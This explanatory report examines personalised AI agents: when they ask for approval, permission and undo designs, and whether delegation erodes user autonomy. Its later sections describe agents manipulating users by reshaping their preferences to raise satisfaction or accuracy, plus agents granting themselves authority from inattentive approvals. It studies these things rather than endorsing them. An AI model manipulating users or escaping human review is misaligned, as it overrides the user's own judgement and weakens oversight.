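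Communication was near the top of this list, although sending an email was the task that most worried the students using OpenClaw. These results are compatible, because someone may want an agent to do all the writing and still want to press "send". One respondent wanted the AI to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues say that people often preferred this arrangement, but it may be less common than they suggest, because people explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of the written answers. However, some people may have assumed that the AI would ask.

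People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, as did people who had already used AI for the same task. Privacy worries made no detectable difference after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. The survey can't show whether experience makes people more willing to delegate or whether willing people try AI first. Respondents were also answering about imaginary agents and may behave differently once they have a real one.

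### How approval changes with experience

The best data on real behaviour come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, it used to ask before each action, but users could let it act without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

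Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Users who approve each step can reject a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

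It is also unclear how well this way of working would suit an agent that handles travel and email. A programmer can watch a long task, test the result and usually restore an earlier version, but the traveller's agent can buy a ticket in seconds while she is in a meeting. On Anthropic's service for developers, where nearly half of agents' actions involved software engineering, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The share would probably be higher for an agent that mostly sends messages and makes purchases.

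Asking for approval more often doesn't guarantee more control, because people may not read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, which could be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out how well people spot a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

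The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that each question makes people pay less attention to the next.

The expected-cost rule assumes that the user always gives the right answer. If she catches a wrong action only with probability $d$, asking prevents a smaller loss, and it is worthwhile only when

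$$(1-p)\,d\,C > k.$$

If the traveller caught 13.6% of wrong flights, asking about the £100 ticket would save her 68p on average and cost her £1. She would have to catch at least 20% of them for asking to be worthwhile. But buying without asking would still cost her £5 per flight on average, so the agent should look for a better way of asking or a ticket that she can cancel.

### Permissions, previews and undo

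Designers can give users control before, during or after an action, and each method changes a different part of the calculation.

| Method | What the user does | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed permission | Sets a rule in advance | Saves $k$ each time the rule applies |
| Learned permission | Answers some questions, from which the agent predicts the rest | Saves $k$, but adds wrong predictions |
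| Preview | Checks the exact action before it happens | Raises $d$ |
| Undo | Notices a mistake and reverses it | Lowers $C$ |

#### Fixed permissions

Fixed permissions are the easiest to predict, since the user can tell in advance which actions need her approval. Pochampally and colleagues suggest setting them by type of action, so that an agent might, for example, always ask before sending an email but never before searching files. They also warn that too many settings may lead people to allow or block everything.

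Users can easily give an agent more permission than they intend. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A traveller who lets her agent "manage bookings" may make a similar mistake if she is thinking of seat changes but the permission also covers cancellations.

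#### Approval in Muse and Gemini Spark

Muse and Gemini Spark (now called Tasks in Gemini) have fixed rules for when to ask the user. Shivam reports in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* that both require approval for certain actions, such as sending emails or making purchases, and that it is still difficult to decide which actions should require it. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel controls internet access and sensitive actions. This should make Muse's limits more reliable than an instruction that the model may fail to follow.

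Google's agent also asks the user to confirm every task that involves browsing, after Chrome has asked her once to connect the agent, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. When the traveller confirms a task at the start, she learns that the agent will use websites but not which ticket it will pick, so it still needs to ask her again before it pays.

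The agent may not always ask that second question. Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) reports that sensitive actions still need approval, even though the agent can now use people's saved passwords. But in May, Android Authority described a warning on a leaked set-up screen that the agent might sometimes share sensitive information or make purchases without asking. Google may have improved this since.

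#### Previews

A preview shows the user the exact details of an action before the agent takes it, such as the text and recipient of an email. Fifteen of the 20 OpenClaw students asked for better previews, their most common request. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. People may read plans more carefully than single commands, but plans probably also contain more that people want to change.

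A good preview should make mistakes easy to see. If the traveller asked for an aisle seat and the agent found only a middle one, the preview should show that first instead of listing it among 12 other details. Previews are harder for long tasks, because the agent may need the result of the fourth step to choose the fifth. It could at least pause before the first step that can't be reversed.

#### Undo

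Undo lets the agent act immediately and leaves the user to correct mistakes. It helps only if she notices them in time. Suppose the traveller can cancel the £100 flight for £2 within a day, and she notices 80% of wrong bookings before the deadline. A wrong booking then costs her

$$0.8 \times £2 + 0.2 \times £100 = £21.60$$

on average. With $p$ at 95%, the expected loss is £1.08, so the agent should still ask, though only just. If she noticed 90% of wrong bookings, the expected loss would fall to 59p, and the agent could book without asking. A clear message about what it has just bought may therefore be as useful as the right to cancel.

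Some actions can't be undone. Once a client has read an email, the traveller can only apologise. The agent could wait ten minutes before sending it, which gives her time to cancel the email but doesn't help if she is asleep.

### Learned permissions

Learned permissions are meant to spare users most questions by predicting their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They had about 200 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding which of their details it could give to various services. For each detail, people could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

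A model that combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people correctly predicted 85.1% of the later decisions about whether to share something. Always predicting that people would share would have been right 69% of the time. But when people had refused to share, the model wrongly predicted 15.2% of the time that they would agree. When Wu and colleagues limited it to its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three-quarters.

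These figures leave out the hardest cases, because Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of all decisions about data that the task needed, people chose an answer that told the assistant to ask again next time. The model can predict people's firm decisions, but nobody tested whether it can recognise when they want to decide for themselves.

Some people are also harder to predict than the average. One participant usually shared data about travel, health and the home, but not about finances, shopping or social life. The model was right about this person only 49% of the time, probably because it applied their habits in one area to another. Choices also varied within a single area. For travel tasks, people chose "always share" for 50.8% of the details requested by a weather service, but only 17.8% of those requested from online storage, where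 they might keep a scan of their passport.

### Should authority ever be inferred from past approvals?

An agent that has asked the same question many times and always heard "yes" seems to have good grounds to stop asking. Pochampally and colleagues mention the idea of inferring an agent's limits from the actions its user has approved and stopped. The expected-cost rule shows how many approvals this would take. If the agent estimates $p$ with Laplace's rule, then after $n$ approvals and no refusals the chance that the next action is unwanted is $1/(n+2)$. It can act alone when

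$$\frac{C}{n+2} < k, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{C}{k} - 2.$$

When $k$ is £1, the agent needs 9 approvals if a mistake costs £10, 99 if it costs £100 and 999 if it costs £1,000. So it could soon learn to reorder cereal without asking, but the traveller will probably never approve enough flights for it to buy expensive ones without asking.

Even these numbers are too low if she doesn't read the questions carefully. Suppose the agent proposes the right flight 95% of the time, and she approves all the right ones but catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones, the same share as Anthropic's testers. She then approves 99.3% of its proposals. An agent that assumes her approvals are always correct will put $p$ at 99.3%, calculate an expected loss of £0.68 per flight and start buying tickets without asking, when the real expected loss is £5. It will then no longer get the answers that might have corrected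 its estimate.

People can also approve something because they trust the agent's judgement. In the study by Wu and colleagues, when people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of information, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. An agent that learned from these answers would treat its own unnecessary requests as the user's preference.

Even careful approvals are evidence about $p$, not about $R$. If the traveller has approved 50 emails to clients without changing a word, her approvals show that the agent writes well, but she may still want to check the next one because it will go out under her name.

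For these reasons, an agent probably shouldn't infer authority to do anything that is expensive, irreversible or visible to other people. Instead, it can use past approvals to suggest a rule. After the ninth cereal order, it could ask whether to reorder the same brand without asking, up to £10 a week for the next three months. She has to answer one more question, but she decides how far the permission goes and knows that it exists. For actions that cost little and are easy for her to reverse, such as moving newsletters to a folder, inferring permission seems fine as long as the agent tells her what it did.

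Agents can have much more freedom to learn to ask more often. If the traveller rejects two hotel bookings in a row, her agent can start checking with her about hotels without getting permission first. If it has misunderstood her, she has to answer a few unnecessary questions, and she can tell it to stop.

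## Does a personalised agent leave its user freer?

A user can fully control each of her agent's actions and still run less of her own life than before. Whether she does depends partly on what personal autonomy requires. Philosophers disagree about that, and the same agent can support her autonomy on one account and undermine it on another.

### Endorsed desires and real options

On what I will call the endorsement account, people are autonomous, roughly, when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Gerald Dworkin and others developed this account from an idea in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One drug addict craves the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him, so when he takes it he acts on a desire he rejects. Another addict is glad to have the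 craving.

On the capacity account, freedom depends on what a person is able to do. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that to be autonomous, a person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the need for options with a man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat, and he might endorse his choice, but he has nothing important to decide.

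Suppose the traveller answers work email until midnight and wishes she didn't. Her agent learns which messages can wait and holds them until morning, so she spends her evenings with her baby. On the endorsement account, this makes her more autonomous. Over three years the agent also starts declining invitations, picking clients and planning her trips. She no longer knows what she is turning down, and wouldn't know whom to ask if she wanted a different kind of work. On the capacity account, she has lost some autonomy, even though she likes the results.

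### Whose values does the agent follow?

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) give the main argument in favour of fitting, which is that it can increase autonomy by letting users adapt a language model to their own goals and values instead of accepting the provider's choices. They wrote before the main chatbots offered much personalisation, so their argument is about what fitting could do and is not based on evidence from users.

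Its best point is that an unfitted model isn't neutral. Companies trained models on feedback from small groups of paid workers, typically fewer than 100. In one project, five contractors supplied half the data. A user who refused personalisation therefore got a model fitted to those workers and to the company's instructions. Developers now also train models on data generated from written principles, but someone other than the user still writes those principles.

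Kirk and colleagues say the benefit arises only if there are sufficient protections over how the system collects personal data, because autonomy depends on people taking part without pressure. They also warn about systems that infer people's values from very little, citing one that took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence. Their argument is therefore much stronger for settings the traveller chooses herself than for inference, which may serve her well without her deciding anything.

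Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, are more worried about what users give up. They describe autonomy as acting on motives of one's own, and they see a tension between how much an assistant does for its user and how far she remains the one who decides. Several kinds of harm could follow:

- **Emotional dependence.** A user who can't bear to part with an assistant is easier to manipulate.
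- **Material dependence.** A visually impaired person might not register for a support programme because an assistant already helps with finding the way. If the company then withdraws the assistant, that person has neither.
- **Less personal growth.** An assistant fitted to please its user may never challenge her, so she has fewer reasons to question her assumptions.

The company behind a personalised agent can withdraw features that users rely on. In early 2023, for example, Luka discontinued some features of Replika, a companion chatbot that people had relied on for friendship. People probably get less attached to software that books flights, however.

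*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robot support, which helps a user act, from substitution, which replaces her judgement or action. A robot can move from support to substitution without coercing anyone, by finishing tasks the user could do herself or showing her only the options it rates best. She may then defer to it more often and lose confidence and skill. Developers could easily miss this, because a robot that anticipates needs and saves effort scores well on engagement and efficiency.

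This conceptual review draws on earlier research and debates among invited experts, and has no new data on how often substitution happens. Its examples include a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. Robots have been more persuasive than screens in some studies, so the effects may be weaker for an agent on a phone, though the distinction between support and substitution applies to both.

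Supporters of fitting have a good reply to much of this. An unfitted agent that booked all the traveller's trips would leave her just as out of practice at booking, and it would book worse trips. Most of the objection is therefore about agents acting independently, whether or not they are fitted. Dependence can also make people freer. Someone who can cross a city alone with an AI assistant's help has more options than someone who has to wait for a companion.

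The critics can answer that those options last only as long as the company keeps the service running, which the user cannot control through her settings. Fitting the agent to her also makes it harder to leave, because a new agent would start without the user model she has spent years correcting, unless she can transfer it. A right to export the user model would help with this, but it would not restore any skills she has lost.

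The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kirk and colleagues list over-reliance among the risks of personalisation, and Gabriel and colleagues don't want people to give up assistants. They suggest borrowing shared decision-making from medicine, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes her preferences and circumstances. That model draws partly on feminist philosophers' work on relational autonomy, the idea that relationships can support a person's autonomy as well as restrict it. An agent that offers the traveller three suitable flights and explains the differences would fit this model, but it would take more of the time she wanted the agent to save.

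### Do agents narrow people's choices?

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents choose differently from the people they act for. It looked at distinctiveness, which is how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's, and diversity, which is how varied one person's own choices are.

Their first study used records collected between 2007 and 2012 from 1,000 American Facebook users. The researchers took 100 pages that each user followed, such as pages for musicians or hobbies, and grouped them into 50 pairs. GPT-4o then picked one page from each pair, both as a generic agent with no information about the user and as a personalised agent. The personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile based on their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. About 42,000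 pairs remained after the researchers removed those where either agent gave an invalid answer.

They measured distinctiveness by how few people followed the chosen pages. For diversity of topic, they used normalised entropy, which shows how evenly choices are spread over $k$ categories:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of choices in category $i$. If someone picks twelve films, two from each of six genres, $H$ is 1. Four films from each of three genres give 0.61, and twelve from one genre give 0. The researchers also measured psychological diversity, meaning how much the typical personalities of the pages' followers differed from page to page.

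The second study had a better baseline. Its 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues: 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person, either with no information about them or with a 20-line profile drawn from their ChatGPT history. The study used "psychological diversity" in a rather different sense, to mean how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed in meaning.

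The table shows how much the agents' choices differed from the baseline, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| | Facebook, generic | Facebook, personalised | Catalogues, generic | Catalogues, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Diversity of topic | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

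Generic agents made people's choices more alike, and in the second study the effect was very large. Personalisation mostly prevented this, and in the second study the personalised agent's choices were more unusual than people's own. It also reduced the variety within each person's choices, but this effect was small and inconsistent. The personalised agent reduced topic diversity on Facebook but made no detectable difference in the catalogues.

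The Facebook study also can't show that agents choose more narrowly than people do, because it compared the agents' choices with random ones. Any consistent way of choosing, including a person picking her favourites, probably gives less variety than random choice. The second study supports this, since people's own choices there were clearly less varied than random ones.

Whether the agent chose items one at a time or all at once affected topic variety more than whether it was personalised. Matz and colleagues also tested an agent that received the person's own picks from the same catalogue and chose further items one at a time, adding each new pick to the record it worked from. Its choices were 1.36 standard deviations less varied in topic than people's own. When an agent with the same information chose the whole list at once, the gap was only 0.03. An agent can balance a list it chooses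 all at once, but nothing steers it away from another thriller when it picks a single item. Real agents mostly work one request at a time and learn from past choices, so the larger gap may be more realistic. These agents couldn't pick anything the person had already chosen, so the comparison is imperfect.

A more encouraging result is that the order in which participants browsed the catalogues, before the agents chose anything, had no detectable effect on how varied the participants' choices were. The order was random, meant for a general audience, or personalised to the participant. This suggests that an agent can sort options for its user without narrowing her choices, provided she can see all the options and picks for herself.

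None of these measures shows whether anyone became less free. Nobody watched the films the agent picked or said whether they endorsed its choices, and nobody used an agent for months. A parent who wants twelve cartoons for a long journey has no use for variety. Variety matters more to the capacity account, because people need to come across alternatives to change their aims. But even on that account, entropy doesn't measure the important thing, which is whether the user could find something different if she wanted to. Matz and colleagues suggest giving users a dial for how much the agent explores. The dial would at least let her choose, though she may not notice that she needs it.

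### When the agent changes what its user wants

An agent can influence its user's preferences as well as serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it for fast food. Her earlier and later preferences conflict, and the assistant may have helped to create the later one. If its developers trained it to maximise her satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health, which leaves her truly satisfied, works better than encouraging her to eat well.

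Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the person's reward function change. At step $t$ the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ is how good the agent's action $a_t$ seems to someone in that state. (I have left out the state of the outside world.) The agent's actions affect which state comes next. A natural goal is to please the person at every moment:

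$$\max \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t).$$

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, which costs the system 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives it 100 points each time afterwards. If doing nothing earns zero, then $H$ rounds of conspiracy theories earn

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

From the third round onwards, the system does better by changing Bob than by respecting his original wishes.

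Something similar could happen with the traveller without anyone intending it. Her agent correctly predicts 95% of her trips overall, but 99.5% of the routine ones. If she stopped taking unusual trips, its accuracy would rise to 99.5% even though it had become no better at predicting. An agent trained to maximise accuracy could therefore score higher by making unusual trips seem like too much trouble.

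One response is to judge everything by the user's original preferences. A developer does this by training a personal reward model once and then optimising the agent against it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot fitted to his current preferences. If he approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them, including ones he would otherwise have come to question. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because by then he may repeat the preferences the chatbot has reinforced.

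They compare eight goals that an agent could have, and find a problem with each:

| Preferences the agent tries to satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the agent for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the agent's influence |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old wishes or make the later person miserable |
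| Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the agent with almost nothing to do |
| Those at each moment, without planning ahead | Makes the agent less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| One set that somebody judges to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| All the sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the agent at least as highly as no agent | Often allows only inaction |

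These results concern ideal agents in small invented examples. They show what training can reward, but not that any current product has learned to change its users. They still raise a serious problem for the endorsement account. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he approves of his new preferences, and Alice approves of hers. If endorsement were enough, a manipulative agent could pass the test by changing what its user endorses.

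The capacity account does better here, because under it Bob's freedom depends on whether he still comes across opposing evidence and could change his mind again. It also explains why some influence is fine. An agent that tells the traveller about a night train she had never heard of gives her a new option, even if she starts to prefer trains as a result, whereas an agent that stops showing her flights takes one away. Harder cases include an agent that always lists flights but describes them in a slightly discouraging way.

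### Skill, reliance and regret

The largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives, *Who's in Charge?*, is about a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her values.

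Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The classifications are approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

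About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that a user had already acted against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. Few users rate conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who fits an agent to its user's approval may teach it to take over decisions the user would rather have made. Sharma and colleagues also tested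 one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

Applying these rates to personalised agents would be a mistake. Under the classification, handing over many decisions in different areas of life is a severe warning sign, but that is how people are supposed to use a product like Muse, so a user who delegates only her chores could get an alarming score. On the other hand, the chatbot's users had to send those messages themselves, which gave them a last chance to reconsider that an agent with permission to send email removes.

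The study doesn't follow people over time either. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that the worrying patterns became more common. But they couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

There is even less long-term evidence on skills. Nobody seems to have followed users of personalised agents for months and then tested what they could do without them. The concern is common. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and people's sense of self, lists agency and autonomy as one of four main areas of risk, but that doesn't show how often the harm occurs. The closest evidence in this report is the much older and narrower finding that the highly accurate menus left people worse at unfamiliar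 tasks.

Users may lose skills without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't been disempowered. In their view, a lost skill matters only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. This seems broadly right, although it assumes the GPS keeps working. By this standard, the traveller can safely forget how to compare fares, as long as she could find another agent or relearn the skill.

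People often form preferences while they are choosing. If a user has an agent write to her sister after a quarrel, she may never work out what she wanted to say, and she might approve the draft just because it sounds reasonable.

A useful experiment would randomly assign people to a generic agent, a personalised one or none, then have them all plan something important without help after six months. Researchers should measure how many alternatives people consider and whether they can explain what they want, as well as how quickly they finish, and ask which of the past six months' decisions they still endorse. The traveller could try a small version herself by planning one trip a year without the agent. Being slower to find a cheap fare would give her little reason to worry, but if she can't decide where she would like to go, she should probably make more of these choices herself.
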